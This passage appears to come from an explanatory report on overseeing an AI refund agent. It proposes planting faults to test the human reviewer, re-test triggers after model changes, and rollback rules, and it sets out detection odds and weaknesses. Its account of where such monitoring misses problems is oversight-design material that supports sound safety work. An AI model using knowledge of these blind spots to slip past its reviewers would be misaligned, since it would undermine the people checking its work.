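The scores should not affect pay or dismissal. An employee who fears a low score has reason to flag every doubtful refund, which would raise the hit rate but delay refunds to honest customers. Retraining employees after poor results, as airports do, is reasonable if the company also checks whether the dashboard or the workload was the cause. An outside certifier needs only the employees' combined results.

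The company might prefer to recheck real decisions, which needs no invented records but would be very slow. If the employee stops 70% of the wrong refunds, only about one decision in 670 is a mistake that got through. To find ten, somebody would have to recheck about 6,700 decisions, which is most of a month's work.

### A re-test rule for the refund agent

Suppose the employee stopped 70% of the planted faults in the first test, and the company can accept anything above 50%. A re-test rule could have three parts:

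- After any change to the model, approval settings, dashboard or workload, the employee completes a repeat trial with 20 planted faults in a copy of the system.
- Every month, the company plants 20 new faults in live work, about one per working day.
- If the employee stops fewer than 10 of the 20 in either check, the agent needs approval for every refund over €50 until a full test gives a better result. After a model change, the company can also go back to the old model.

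With one fault in every 50 decisions, a repeat trial takes two and a half working days. If the provider updates the model four times a year, the trials take ten working days a year. The trials and the monthly samples together use 320 faults a year, so the company would need to generate faults with software or share a fault bank with others.

The table shows how often the rule would respond, treating each fault as an independent trial.

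| Share of faults the employee really stops | Chance that one check triggers the rule | Chance that at least one of three monthly samples does |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2% | 5% |
| 60% | 13% | 34% |
| 50% | 41% | 80% |
| 40% | 76% | 99% |

The rule would probably detect a collapse within a month or two, but it could take much longer to detect a modest decline. It would also cause some false alarms. Even if the employee stayed at 70% all year, there would be a 24% chance that the 12 monthly samples and four repeat trials would trigger the rule at least once. The company could improve these odds by planting more faults, but that would make the employee's work even less like normal refund handling.

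Another weakness of a repeat trial is that it takes place just after a change, when the employee may be unusually careful. The monthly samples can show whether that care lasts, but they are too slow to catch a sudden problem early. If a new model misreads one currency, it could send out dozens of wrong payments before the next sample is complete. The company could reduce that risk by giving the new model only a tenth of the requests for the first few days.

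Neither check covers kinds of mistake that are missing from the fault bank, and a new model may well make such mistakes. A replacement for this employee would also have to start with a repeat trial, even if nothing else had changed.

Testing the employee with planted faults also changes the job. With the current model, the employee would see about 40 real faults and 20 planted ones a month. If a better model produced only two real faults a month, the planted ones would outnumber the real ones ten to one. The planted faults might keep the employee more alert, but they would also give the employee good reason to assume that any fault on the screen was only a test. To counter this, the company should require the same response to every fault and reveal which ones were planted only after the employee has dealt with them.
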